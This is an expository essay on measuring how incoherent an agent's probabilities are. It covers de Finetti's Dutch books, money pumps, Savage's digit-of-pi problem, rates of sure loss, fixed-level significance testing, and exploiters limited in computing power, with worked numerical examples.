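# Degrees of Incoherence and Coherence Relative to Computationally Bounded Exploiters

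## Betting prices, sure loss and the cost of computation

An agent's probabilities are coherent when no set of bets, each acceptable to the agent at those probabilities, would lose it money however things turn out. A set that guarantees such a loss is called a Dutch book. The idea comes from the theory of subjective probability, which treats a probability as a price at which someone will bet. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists now apply it to people, markets and software. Full coherence is very demanding because an agent has to respect every logical connection among the claims it prices, including connections that no computer could work out in the lifetime of the universe. Researchers have therefore developed measures of how incoherent an agent is, and criteria that only require an agent to withstand exploiters (parties who try to profit from its errors) with limited computing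 power.

### De Finetti's game

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined coherence in 1931 through a game between two players. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, set it out in four moves. A moderator names some uncertain quantities. The agent announces a price $p_i$ for each quantity $X_i$. The exploiter picks finitely many of them and chooses a stake $s_i$ for each: a positive stake makes the agent the buyer at its own price, a negative stake makes it the seller. Then the moderator settles up. If the world turns out to be $\omega$, the agent receives

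$$\sum_i s_i\,[X_i(\omega) - p_i]$$

and the exploiter receives the same sum with the sign reversed. When $X_i$ is a claim rather than, say, a temperature, $X_i(\omega)$ is 1 if the claim is true in $\omega$ and 0 if it is false, and the price doubles as the agent's probability for the claim. (Statisticians call the price a "prevision".)

Suppose the agent posts a price of 0.6 for a bet on rain tomorrow and 0.6 for a bet on no rain. The exploiter sets both stakes at 1. The agent pays 1.20 for the two bets and exactly one of them pays 1, so the agent loses 0.20 whether or not it rains. If both prices were 0.4, the exploiter would set both stakes at −1, buy the pair for 0.80 and collect 1. The exploiter can guarantee a profit whenever the two prices don't add up to 1.

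De Finetti's theorem generalises this. A set of prices avoids sure loss if and only if a single probability distribution makes every price the expected value of its quantity. For claims, this means the prices obey the ordinary rules of probability.

If all the prices are expectations under one distribution, every bet has an expected value of zero, and so does every collection of bets. A total that averages zero cannot be negative in every possible world, so there is no Dutch book. To prove the converse, Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*, puts the payoffs per unit of stake into a matrix, with a row for each possible world and a column for each claim. Gordan's theorem, a result in linear algebra, says that exactly one of two things is true of any such matrix. Either some choice of stakes makes the total negative in every row, which is a Dutch book, or some set of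 non-negative weights on the rows, not all zero, makes every column's weighted sum zero. Scaled to add up to 1, those weights are a probability distribution under which the average truth value of each claim equals its posted price. Coherent prices rule out the first case, so they always match some distribution, even if the agent never wrote one down.

The theorem also determines the price of conditional bets, which the moderator calls off if some condition fails. Suppose an agent prices a bet on E at 0.5 and a bet on "E and F" at 0.3. Its price for a bet on F that is called off if E is false must then be 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If it posts 0.7, the exploiter sells it that conditional bet, buys "E and F" from it for 0.3, sells it 0.7 of a bet on E for 0.35, and gains 0.05 in every case.

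Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, gives an example whose incoherence is harder to spot than that of the rain example. A doctor thinks that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three genes, and studies find each gene in 60% of patients. This gives prices of 0.6 for a bet on each gene and 1 for a bet on each of the three claims that a patient has at least one gene of a given pair. The exploiter buys the three gene bets for 1.80 and sells the three pair bets for 3.00. It gains 0.20 if the patient has one or two of the genes, and 1.20 if the patient has none or all three. The prices are incoherent because, if every patient has at least two genes, the three gene prices must add up to at least 2. If any one of the six prices is removed, the other five are coherent, so an exploiter that examines at most five at a time will find nothing wrong.

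Coherent prices can still be terrible forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150% is coherent.

An agent can also protect itself by quoting two prices, a lower one at which it buys and a higher one at which it sells. If it buys both bets on rain and bets on no rain at 0.4, and sells them at 0.6, no exploiter can guarantee a profit from it. Seidenfeld and colleagues cite a 1961 theorem by C. A. B. Smith that, in general, no Dutch book exists if the two prices are the lowest and highest probabilities in some convex set of coherent distributions. However, the agent declines every bet offered at a price between the two.

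### Money pumps

An agent can also lose money for certain because of its preferences, even if it states no probabilities. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses cycles like this, and other patterns of preference, to defend the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. In one of the book's examples, a job candidate holds contract A, and a dean charges 20 dollars for each change of contract. The candidate pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The candidate now has the original contract and 60 dollars less, and the dean can offer the same trades again.

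A money pump thus exploits incoherent preferences in the way a Dutch book exploits incoherent betting prices. The bets in a Dutch book can all be offered at once, whereas the trades in a money pump come one after another. An agent that foresees the whole sequence may refuse the first trade, so when computation is limited, its safety can depend on how far ahead it can look.

### Savage's digit of pi

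Logical consistency is a special case of coherence. Mundici proves that an agent that prices every claim on a list at 1 is coherent exactly when all the claims can be true together. If they cannot, the exploiter sells the agent a bet on each of the $m$ claims, collects $m$, and pays out at most $m-1$.

The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π would, "in order to comply fully with the theory, have to compute that digit", even if the computation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that any such allowance would lead to paradox, but could not show it.

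The problem arises because a mathematical truth holds in every possible world $\omega$, even if the agent has not computed it. Seidenfeld and colleagues use the example of the sixth decimal digit of π, which is 2. An agent that has not worked this out might price a bet on each of the ten possible digits at 0.1. These prices add up to 1, but the bet on 2 pays 1 in every possible world, so an exploiter who buys it for 0.10 makes 0.90 for certain. The only coherent price for that bet is 1. Separate buying and selling prices don't help much here, since an agent that sells the bet for anything below 1 still loses for sure.

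The same goes for any mathematical truth, and for any two claims that are equivalent but don't look it. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, perhaps by computing 40² − 3². Far fewer can find the prime factors of 1591, although the claim that they are 43 and 37 is equivalent to the first claim. An agent that prices the two claims differently is incoherent. This standard assumes what philosophers call logical omniscience, that the agent knows every consequence of what it knows.

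Seidenfeld and colleagues review two older solutions and find neither satisfactory. One is to require the agent to respect fewer logical connections. Garber (1983) kept only those that come from connectives such as "and" and "not", and Gaifman (2004) restricted the rules by which one claim entails another. But the gaps in a real agent's reasoning need not match any such rule, and the proposals include no account of how to make decisions with the resulting probabilities.

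The other way out uses I. J. Good's device of an assistant who withholds information from the statistician. The assistant draws random points in a circle and reports only how often they land in a certain region. The region is the square inscribed in the circle, which covers 2/π of the circle's area, but the statistician doesn't know that and can treat the share as an ordinary unknown. In the worked example, $10^{16}$ draws bring the statistician to a probability of at least 0.999 that the digit is 2. The statistician's probabilities stay coherent throughout, but only because the assistant doesn't reveal that the region is the square. Someone must still specify what the statistician knows about π precisely enough to decide what to hide.

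### Computable, efficient, hard to predict

Savage's digit is computable, which means that some fixed procedure always finishes with the right answer, however long it takes. Many other questions are not, and Church and Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can sort all mathematical statements into those that a given formal system proves, those it disproves and those it leaves undecided. Whether a statement has a proof of at most 1,000 symbols is computable, because a machine can try every string up to that length. But there are around $2^{1000}$ such strings, and Aaronson notes that the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before the machine finished.

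Complexity theorists ask how the running time grows with the size $n$ of the input. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, and this is what "efficient" usually means in formal work. Multiplying two $n$-digit numbers by the grade-school method takes about $n^2$ steps, so it runs in polynomial time. The fastest method that Aaronson gives for the reverse task, splitting an $n$-digit number into its prime factors, takes around $2^{n^{1/3}}$ steps, which eventually outgrows every power of $n$. The definition is crude because it counts a procedure that takes $n^{10000}$ steps as efficient but not one that takes $1.00000001^n$. Researchers keep it partly because such cases rarely come up in practice, and partly because an efficient procedure that calls another efficient procedure is still efficient.

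Exact coherence is intractable in general. Finger recounts a proof that deciding whether given prices on logically related claims are coherent is NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a machine can check in polynomial time. Hardly any complexity theorist expects an efficient method for such problems to exist. The agent's prices have to fit a probability distribution over possible worlds, and $n$ basic facts make up to $2^n$ of these worlds. But coherence is hard to compute only when it is *informative*, meaning that the prices also have to reflect evidence. For claims built out of basic facts with "and", "or" and "not", an agent could pick a truth value for each basic fact at random and price every claim at 0 or 1 to match. This would take very little computation and the prices would be coherent, but they would be of little use as forecasts.

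The last notion is a sequence that is hard for a bounded observer to predict. No polynomial-time procedure, given the bits so far, can guess the next bit correctly noticeably more than half the time. Pseudorandom generators are meant to produce such sequences by stretching a short random seed into a long string of bits. They are only conjectured to exist, but modern cryptography depends on them. One candidate, the Blum–Micali generator, starts from a secret number $x$, repeatedly replaces $x$ with the remainder of $g^x$ on division by a large prime (with $g$ fixed), and outputs a bit each time according to whether $x$ is in the lower half of its range. Anyone who could predict the bits could also recover exponents from such remainders, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer.

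An observer with unlimited time can try every seed, keep the one that fits the bits so far, and work out all the rest. A price of 0.5 on the next bit is therefore incoherent for the same reason as a price of 0.1 on the digit 2. But if the conjecture holds, no efficient exploiter can expect to make more than a negligible profit from the price of 0.5.

### How much, and to whom

The size of a sure loss is separate from the difficulty of finding it. The agent that posted 0.6 twice loses 0.20, and an exploiter needs only addition to find that loss. The agent that posted 0.1 for each possible value of the sixth decimal of π loses 0.90 to anyone who can look up that digit. If the bet were on the millionth decimal, the exploiter would need a computer for a moment. If it were on decimal number $10^{100}$, the guaranteed loss would still be 0.90 in de Finetti's sense, but no known method would let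 an exploiter work out which of the ten bets to buy.

A Dutch book guarantees an exploiter a profit from an incoherent agent, but the amount depends on the stakes. Multiplying all the stakes by 1,000 turns a loss of 0.20 into a loss of 200, so *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a paper on probabilistic reasoning in AI agents, treats the Dutch book as a yes-or-no test. Seidenfeld and colleagues use rounding to illustrate why such a test is not enough. An agent that rounds coherent probabilities to ten decimal places may end up incoherent, and so may one that rounds them to two, but it would be odd to call the two equally defective. They therefore divide the guaranteed loss by a measure of the size of the bets, which gives a rate of incoherence.

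An exploiter also needs enough computation to find the bets. An agent may have little reason to correct errors that only an impossibly powerful exploiter could find, which would partly answer Savage. The best-known criterion that limits the exploiter's computation is logical induction. According to the summary in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), it defines rational credence as unexploitability by traders that run in polynomial time.

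## Rates of sure loss

A sure loss grows with the stakes, so its size alone cannot measure how incoherent an agent's prices are. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) therefore divides the sure loss by the amount that one of the parties has to put up, called that party's escrow. Like the rate of return on an investment, the result stays the same when all the stakes double.

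In a single bet on a claim, each party's escrow is the most it can lose. If the agent buys the bet at 0.6, its escrow is 0.6. The exploiter receives 0.6 and may have to pay out 1, so its escrow is 0.4. If the agent sells the bet at that price instead, the two escrows are swapped. In both cases they add up to the stake, which is 1.

A Dutch book contains several bets, so the separate escrows need a total. Seidenfeld and colleagues list seven conditions that any escrow function should meet:

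- The escrow for a single bet is the most that the party can lose on it.
- The total depends only on the escrows of the individual bets.
- Multiplying every individual escrow by a positive number multiplies the total by the same number.
- The order of the bets makes no difference.
- The total changes continuously with each individual escrow, and never falls when one of them rises.
- A bet with an escrow of zero adds nothing.
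- The total is never more than the sum of the individual escrows.

Because the total scales with the bets, the size of the stakes cancels out of the rate. The conditions allow more than one formula for the total, including the sum of the escrows and the largest single escrow. The sum is the highest total the conditions allow, so it gives the lowest rate, and all the results below use it.

### Three rates for the same prices

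The rate of loss is the guaranteed loss divided by the agent's escrow, and the rate of profit is the same loss divided by the exploiter's escrow. The three statisticians later added a neutral rate, which is the loss divided by the sum of the stakes. This departs from the first condition, since the stake on a claim covers what both parties put up. On each measure, an agent's rate of incoherence is the highest rate of any Dutch book against its prices.

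Suppose a football match must end in a home win, an away win or a draw. One agent prices the three results at 0.5 each, and another prices them at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, so both sets of prices add up to 1.5. If the exploiter sells either agent one bet on each result, the agent pays 1.50 and gets back 1, losing 0.50 whatever happens. The agent's escrow is the 1.50 it paid. The exploiter's escrow is 1 minus the price for each bet, or 3 − 1.50 = 1.50 in total. The stakes add up to 3. Dividing the loss of 0.50 by the agent's escrow, the exploiter's escrow and the total stakes gives a rate of loss of 1/3, a rate of profit of 1/3 and a neutral rate of 1/6 against either agent.

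No other book does better against the first agent. If the exploiter sold that agent bets on only two results, it would collect 1.00 and might have to pay all of it back. But *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane 1999) shows that the exploiter can raise its rate of profit against the second agent by leaving out the draw. It then collects 1.30 and pays out at most 1, for a guaranteed profit of 0.30. Its escrow falls to 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so its rate of profit is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The bet on the draw would add 0.2 to the guaranteed profit but tie up another 0.8, a return of only 1/4.

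| | Prices 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Prices 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of loss | 0.5/1.5 = 1/3 | 0.5/1.5 = 1/3 |
| Rate of profit | 0.5/1.5 = 1/3 | 0.3/0.7 = 3/7 |
| Neutral rate | 0.5/3 = 1/6 | 0.5/3 = 1/6 |

Leaving out the draw would lower the second agent's other two rates to 0.3/1.3 (about 0.23) and 0.3/2 (0.15), so the full book is still best on those measures.

For any list of claims of which exactly one is true, if the prices add up to more than 1, the exploiter maximises its rate of profit by including claims in order from the highest price down. After including $k$ claims whose prices add up to $S$, it stops if the next price $p$ satisfies $S \ge 1 + (k-1)p$. In the football example, the exploiter leaves out the draw, priced at 0.2, because the home and away prices add up to 1.3, which is more than 1 + 0.2. If the draw were priced at 0.3, the exploiter would be indifferent about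 including it, and at 0.4 it would include it.

To maximise the rate of loss, the exploiter bets equally on every claim. If $n$ prices add up to $q > 1$, the rate of loss is $(q-1)/q$. If they add up to $r < 1$, the exploiter buys all the bets, and the rate of loss is $(1-r)/(n-r)$. The rate of profit in this second case is $(1-r)/r$, which can be far higher. Suppose an agent prices ten claims, exactly one of which must be true, at 0.05 each. The exploiter buys all ten bets for 0.50 and collects 1, so its rate of profit is 1. But the agent had to set aside 9.50, so its rate of loss is only about 0.05. The rate of profit matters more to an exploiter choosing where to put its money, while the rate of loss matters more to an agent that wants to know what share of its reserves is at risk.

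All three measures can distinguish coarse rounding from fine rounding. An agent that rounds three probabilities of 1/3 to 0.33 has prices that add up to 0.99 and a neutral rate of about 0.003. If it rounds to ten decimal places, the neutral rate is about $3 \times 10^{-11}$.

### Adding a price to an incoherent set

Becoming fully coherent often takes a lot of effort, as Malinsky notes in *Hypothesis Testing, “Dutch Book” Arguments, and Risk* (2015). An agent may know that its prices are incoherent but lack the time to fix them before it has to quote a price for something new. Schervish and colleagues worked out which new prices leave it no worse off.

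Suppose exactly one of $n$ claims is true, and the agent's prices $p_i$ add up to $s < 1$. The new quantity $X$ pays $x_i$ if claim $i$ is true, with the payoffs in order from the lowest, $x_1$, to the highest, $x_n$. Let $\mu = \sum_i x_i p_i$, which would be the expected value of $X$ if the prices were coherent. The exploiter's rate of profit does not rise if and only if the new price $p_X$ satisfies

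$$\mu + (1-s)\,x_1 \;\le\; p_X \;\le\; \mu + (1-s)\,x_n.$$

The prices account for only a share $s$ of the total probability, and the remaining $1-s$ could belong to any of the claims. The lower limit is the expected value of $X$ if the remainder all goes to the claim with the lowest payoff, and the upper limit is the expected value if it all goes to the claim with the highest. So the safe prices are the expected values of $X$ under all the coherent distributions that give each claim at least its posted price. Statisticians call this set of distributions an ε-contamination model, because each one is formed by replacing a share ε of the same fixed distribution with any other distribution. If the original prices are coherent, $s = 1$ and the only safe price is $\mu$.

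For example, suppose an agent prices dry weather at 0.4, rain at 0.3 and snow at 0.1, and one of the three must occur. It then has to price a contract that pays 0 if the day is dry, 1 if it rains and 4 if it snows. Here $\mu$ is 0.7 and the missing probability is 0.2, so any price from 0.7 to 1.5 leaves the rate of profit unchanged. Seidenfeld and colleagues give a narrower range for the rate of loss, which here runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The lower limit spreads the missing probability equally over every outcome except the one with the highest payoff, and the upper limit spreads it equally over every outcome except the one with the lowest.

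The same result covers conditional bets. Suppose the agent has to price a bet on snow that the moderator will call off if the day is dry. Bayes' rule gives a price of 0.1/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.25. The prices that don't raise the rate of profit run from 1/6 to 1/2, which includes 0.25.

It is always safe, for the following reason. Write $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ for the prices of rain, dry weather and snow, and $b = p_3/(p_1+p_3)$ for the price from Bayes' rule. When the moderator calls off the bet, the agent gets its money back, so the bet pays 0 for rain, $b$ for dry weather and 1 for snow. Then $\mu = p_2 b + p_3$. Since $p_3 = b(p_1+p_3)$,

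$$b - \mu = b(1-p_2) - b(p_1+p_3) = b(1-s).$$

Since $b$ lies between 0 and 1, the price exceeds $\mu$ by an amount between 0 and $1-s$, which is exactly the safe range. When the prices add up to more than 1, the same algebra shows that Bayes' rule doesn't raise the rate of loss either. Schervish and colleagues conclude that Bayes' rule can appeal even to someone who is incoherent.

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) measures sure loss for an agent that changes its prices after learning something, rather than pricing all its bets at once. The exploiter can trade with the agent both before and after the update. The measure compares the agent's current probability for each event with the average of its possible probabilities after the update, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each piece of evidence is. If $D$ is the largest gap between the two for any event, the exploiter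 can guarantee itself a share $D/(1+D)$ of the agent's initial wealth, but no more. With a gap of 0.25, the agent would lose a fifth of its wealth.

### Significance tests at a fixed level

Many scientists test every hypothesis at the 0.05 level, accepting a 5% chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis. *A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed-Level Testing* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) measures how incoherent this practice is.

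Statisticians have known since a 1958 paper by David Cox that the convention of testing at the 0.05 level is inconsistent. Seidenfeld and colleagues illustrate this with a measurement that averages 0 under the null hypothesis and 1 under the alternative. In a noisy experiment with a standard deviation of 1.333, the best test at the 0.05 level misses a true alternative 81.4% of the time, and the best at the 0.07 level misses it 76.6% of the time. In a precise experiment with a standard deviation of 0.333, the best test at the 0.05 level misses it 8.8% of the time, and the best at the 0.03 level misses it 13.1% of the time. Someone following the convention would choose the 0.05 test in both experiments.

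Now suppose that a coin toss decides which experiment the scientist runs. Testing at the 0.05 level in both cases gives a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 45.1% chance of a miss. If the scientist uses the 0.07 level for the noisy experiment and the 0.03 level for the precise one, the chance of a false alarm is still 5%, but the chance of a miss falls to 44.9%.

To compute a rate of incoherence, the three statisticians needed betting prices. Classical statisticians don't quote odds on hypotheses, so they derived the prices from preferences between tests. They assume that someone who prefers the 0.05 test would pay out its error rate and receive another test's in exchange. If both kinds of error are equally bad, this trade in the noisy experiment gains 0.07 − 0.05 = 0.02 when the null hypothesis is true and loses 0.814 − 0.766 = 0.048 when the alternative is true. Buying a bet on the null hypothesis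 with a stake of 0.068, at a price of 0.048/0.068 = 0.706 per unit of stake, has the same payoffs. In the precise experiment, the trade loses 0.02 when the null hypothesis is true and gains 0.043 otherwise. This is equivalent to selling a bet on the null hypothesis at 0.043/0.063 = 0.683 per unit of stake.

So the scientist buys a bet at 0.706 and sells the same bet at 0.683. With equal stakes, an exploiter gains 0.023 whichever hypothesis is true. The neutral rate of this book is about 0.012, compared with 0.1 for the agent that prices both rain and no rain at 0.6, so the convention is only slightly incoherent with these four tests.

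Malinsky doubts that such a result gives a scientist who isn't already a Bayesian any reason to change methods. The exploiter in the example has to multiply the second trade by about 1.08 to equalise the stakes, but a scientist can't run a test 1.08 times and would gain nothing from repeating one on the same data. The multipliers could stand for the probabilities of running each test, but that would bring back the coin toss, and statisticians disagree about whether the toss matters once the scientist knows which experiment took place.

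Malinsky prefers an argument without bets. Classical statisticians reject a test if another is at least as good under every hypothesis and better under one. He extends this standard to the combined error rates of several tests. For someone who runs both experiments at the 0.05 level, the chances of a false alarm add up to 0.10 and the chances of a miss to 0.902. With levels of 0.07 and 0.03, the totals are 0.10 and 0.897. A coherent rule, which Malinsky takes from Berry and Viele (2008), lowers the level as the sample grows. Particle physicists require a level of around $3 \times 10^{-7}$ to announce a new particle, however much data they have, and Malinsky argues they could do better.

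I find Malinsky's version more persuasive as advice to scientists, 

since it relies only on error rates that they already use, but it doesn't measure how incoherent the convention is.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

Savage's problem was that an agent has to compute a remote digit of π to be coherent about it. Seidenfeld and colleagues accept that an agent unsure of the digit is incoherent, and ask how incoherent it is and how it can improve.

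The rates of loss and profit are of little help in measuring the size of an agent's errors about mathematical claims. Suppose an agent pays 0.001 for a bet on a mathematical claim that is false. The claim is false in every possible world, so the agent is certain to lose its whole escrow, and its rate of loss is 1. At a price of 0, its rate of loss would be 0, so even the smallest error moves the rate from its minimum to its maximum. The exploiter cannot lose on this bet, so its escrow is 0 and its rate of profit is undefined.

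The neutral rate has neither problem, because it changes continuously with the prices. If a quantity equals a constant $c$ in every world and the agent prices it at $p$, the neutral rate is $|c-p|$. The sixth decimal of π is 2, so if the agent prices a bet that pays 1 when this digit is 2, the neutral rate is 0.9 at a price of 0.1 and 0.2 at a price of 0.8. If the agent prices the digit itself at 4.5, the average of the ten possible digits, the neutral rate is 2.5.

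On this measure, incoherence about a mathematical claim is the same as inaccuracy. An agent can be coherent and badly wrong about the weather, but not about π. An agent therefore can't calculate its own rate of sure loss on a mathematical claim without knowing whether the claim is true.

An incoherent agent can still lower its rate of incoherence by learning from data. Seidenfeld and colleagues consider an agent that wants to estimate a finite number of unknown quantities and starts from a distribution that may be incoherent but rules nothing out. The agent observes a series of independent data points. Its probabilities for the data, given each possible set of values for the unknowns, are coherent and differ from one set to the next. If it keeps applying Bayes' rule, then with probability 1 its neutral rate of incoherence converges to zero and its distribution concentrates on the true values.

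One example of this uses random points in a circle. A share 2/π, or about 0.6366, of the points land in the inscribed square. This time, no assistant has to hide the shape of the region. The agent starts with a flat distribution for the share, which is incoherent because 2/π is a constant. Its first price for the share is 0.5, with an incoherence of 0.137. If 60 of the first 100 points land in the square, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update its price to 61/102, or 0.598, and the incoherence falls to 0.039.

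The convergence is much slower for the digit that Savage's agent would bet on. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of points, so each further decimal place takes about 100 times as many points. After a billion points, the agent's distribution for 2/π has a standard deviation of about $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$, but a shift of $2 \times 10^{-7}$ in 2/π is enough to change the sixth decimal of π. The agent's price for a bet on 2 is therefore still about 0.1, and its incoherence is still about 0.9. A computer could find the digit almost instantly by other methods. The theorem guarantees that the rate approaches zero, but it puts no limit on the computation needed to bring the rate close to zero.

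### The cost of finding the best book

All three rates assume that the exploiter can find the best Dutch book, however much computation that takes. This is realistic when there are few possible worlds. Andrews and Sarkar, who use the neutral rate to score language models, compute it with a linear program, a standard optimisation method that here finds the stakes that maximise the exploiter's lowest profit across all possible worlds. The program has a constraint for every world. The models forecast which of four ranges a stock's daily return will fall into, so there are 4 worlds for one day and 256 for four days. For thirty days there would be about $10^{18}$.

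A weaker exploiter may find a lower rate, or none. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Daniel Dragonevskiy considers exploiters that can combine at most $k$ claims. For any fixed $k$, they can find their best book in polynomial time. The rate they can reach never falls as $k$ rises. For the doctor's six prices on genes and pairs of genes, the neutral rate is zero up to $k = 5$ and 1/30 at $k = 6$ (a gain of 0.20 on total stakes of 6).

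Searching also has a cost that doesn't grow with the stakes. If an exploiter spends 100 to find the book against the doctor, it needs total stakes of 3,000 to break even. A doctor who accepts total stakes of no more than 1,000 is safe from that exploiter, even with the same prices and rate of incoherence.

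## Other measures of incoherence

The neutral rate depends only on the book with the best return per unit staked. Suppose an agent prices both rain and no rain at 0.6, which gives a neutral rate of 0.1. If the agent makes the same mistake about nine unrelated pairs of claims, an exploiter can win ten times as much, but only by betting ten times as much, so the rate is still 0.1. Some philosophers want a measure that also reflects the other nine mistakes, partly to answer the common objection that coherence is an ideal nobody can fully meet. If nobody can, the ideal matters to real agents only if some come closer to it than others and are better off for it.

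### Zynda's ordering

In 1996 the philosopher Lyle Zynda proposed a way to order agents by coherence without numbers. An incoherent agent usually has coherent prices for some of its claims. Roughly, one agent is more coherent than another if its prices are coherent everywhere the other's are, and somewhere the other's are not. The ordering doesn't rank two agents who are incoherent about different topics.

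The philosopher Julia Staffel objects that this ordering ignores the size of the errors. Prices of 0.50 and 0.51 for rain and no rain rank equally with prices of 0.99 and 0.99. The ordering can even be backwards. An agent that rounds its probabilities may be very slightly incoherent about almost everything, including rain. It then ranks below an agent that is wildly incoherent about rain but coherent about everything else. Zynda acknowledged this in a footnote and thought that numerical closeness to coherence was a separate notion worth developing.

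De Bona's *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* shows that looking only at the conflicting parts of an agent's opinions can also mislead. Suppose three doctors describe the patients with a certain disease. The first thinks that at least 60% have both a fever and a rash, the second that at least 50% have a fever without a rash, and the third that at most 80% have a fever. The first two claims contradict each other, since 60% and 50% add up to 110%. The third is consistent with either of them alone, so it seems to play no part in the inconsistency. But if the first doctor lowers 60% to 50%, the first two claims together imply that every patient has a fever, which contradicts the third. De Bona proves that a measure of inconsistency can't meet three conditions at once: it is zero only for consistent sets, it changes continuously with the probabilities, and it is never affected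 by claims outside the minimal inconsistent sets.

### Capping each stake

Staffel's preferred measure still uses Dutch books, but it limits each stake to 1 instead of limiting the total, so the exploiter can make as many bets as it likes. The agent's incoherence is the largest sure loss the exploiter can then force on it, or its capped loss for short. This is the same as dividing the loss by the largest stake rather than by the sum of the stakes. An agent that prices both rain and no rain at 0.6 has a capped loss of 0.2. With ten such pairs, its capped loss is 2.

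*Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) gives an extreme case of what the neutral rate leaves out. If an agent prices a logical certainty at 0, its neutral rate is 1 no matter how it prices everything else. Its capped loss would still rise with each unrelated mistake.

The capped loss depends on how many claims the agent prices. A thousand unrelated pairs of prices that each add up to 1.001 give a capped loss of 1, the same as a single certainty priced at 0. The capped loss is therefore best for comparing agents that price the same claims. An exploiter with a fixed amount to stake cares more about the neutral rate, because it can put all its money into the best book. The capped loss is more relevant where a market limits the size of each bet.

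### Distance to the nearest coherent prices

Another approach doesn't involve betting at all. It measures how far the agent would have to move its prices to make them coherent. If the agent's prices are $p_i$ and some coherent prices for the same claims are $q_i$, two common ways to measure the distance between them are

$$\text{Manhattan: } \sum_i |p_i - q_i| \qquad\qquad \text{Chebyshev: } \max_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

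Other measures define an agent's incoherence as the distance from its prices to the nearest coherent prices. Computer scientists developed such measures for databases of uncertain facts, and critics complained that they were purely geometric. De Bona proved that they also have a meaning in terms of bets, since the Manhattan distance always equals the capped loss and the Chebyshev distance always equals the neutral rate.

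For example, suppose an agent prices rain at 0.9, no rain at 0.1, rain with wind at 0.4 and rain without wind at 0.4. The exploiter buys the bets on the two kinds of rain for a total of 0.80 and sells the agent a bet on rain for 0.90. The payouts cancel whatever the weather, so the exploiter gains 0.10. The largest stake is 1 and the stakes add up to 3, so the capped loss is 0.1 and the neutral rate is 1/30.

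The distances are the same. The agent can become coherent by raising its price for rain with wind from 0.4 to 0.5, and this total change of 0.1 is the smallest possible. To keep the largest single change as small as possible, the agent lowers the price of rain by 1/30 and raises each of the other three prices by 1/30.

A book's guaranteed loss can't exceed its average loss under any coherent prices $q_i$, which is $\sum_i s_i(p_i - q_i)$ for stakes $s_i$. This average is at most $\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$ if no stake is larger than 1 in size, and at most the largest $|p_i - q_i|$ if the sizes of the stakes add up to 1. So no book can guarantee a loss greater than the corresponding distance to the nearest coherent prices, and by De Bona's theorem, the best book guarantees a loss equal to it.

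The exploiter's search for the best stakes and the agent's search for the nearest coherent prices are two forms of the same linear program, so neither search is easier than the other. When the prices are on logically related claims, both are at least as hard as checking coherence, which is NP-complete.

### Learning from an incoherent start

An agent also needs to plan how it will change its prices when it learns something. De Bona and Staffel suggest that an incoherent agent's plan is good if it doesn't increase the agent's capped loss when the exploiter can also bet after the update. Suppose the agent in the example will learn whether it is raining, and plans a price for wind in case it is raining. Any price from 4/9 to 5/9 leaves the capped loss at 0.10. A price of 0.3 would raise it to 0.23.

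Bayes' rule isn't always safe on this measure. Suppose the agent prices no rain at 0.2 instead of 0.1 and keeps its other prices. Bayes' rule divides 0.4, the price of rain with wind, by 0.9, the price of rain, to get 4/9. But the only safe price is now 0.5, and a plan to use 4/9 raises the capped loss from 0.10 to about 0.144. This doesn't contradict the finding of Schervish and colleagues that Bayes' rule is safe, since they considered an agent with one price for each of several mutually exclusive outcomes. Such an agent can only get a price for rain by adding the prices of the two kinds of rain, which gives 0.8, so Bayes' rule gives 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The agent here also prices rain separately, at 0.9 rather than 0.8.

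*Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (Babic 2021) raises a more general problem. Bayesian updating can make an incoherent agent either more or less coherent, depending on the data it happens to see. If we judge agents by their coherence, we therefore judge them partly by their luck. Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that incoherence about fixed quantities shrinks to zero under Bayes' rule in the long run, but their proof doesn't rule out temporary increases.

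### Guaranteed accuracy

Some philosophers judge probabilities by how close they are to the truth. A standard measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the agent's prices and the truth values, 1 for true and 0 for false. If an agent prices both rain and no rain at 0.6, its score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. If it priced both at 0.5, its score would always be 0.50, which is more accurate by 0.02. The squared distance between the two pairs of prices is also 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

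Molinari proved in *Synthese* in 2024 that this match holds for any continuous score that adds up over claims and is strictly proper, meaning that any coherent agent expects its own probabilities to score best. For each such score, the distance from the agent's prices to some coherent prices is how much worse the agent's prices would score on average than the coherent prices if the coherent prices were the true probabilities. The distance to the nearest coherent prices equals the largest improvement in accuracy that the agent could guarantee by switching to other prices.

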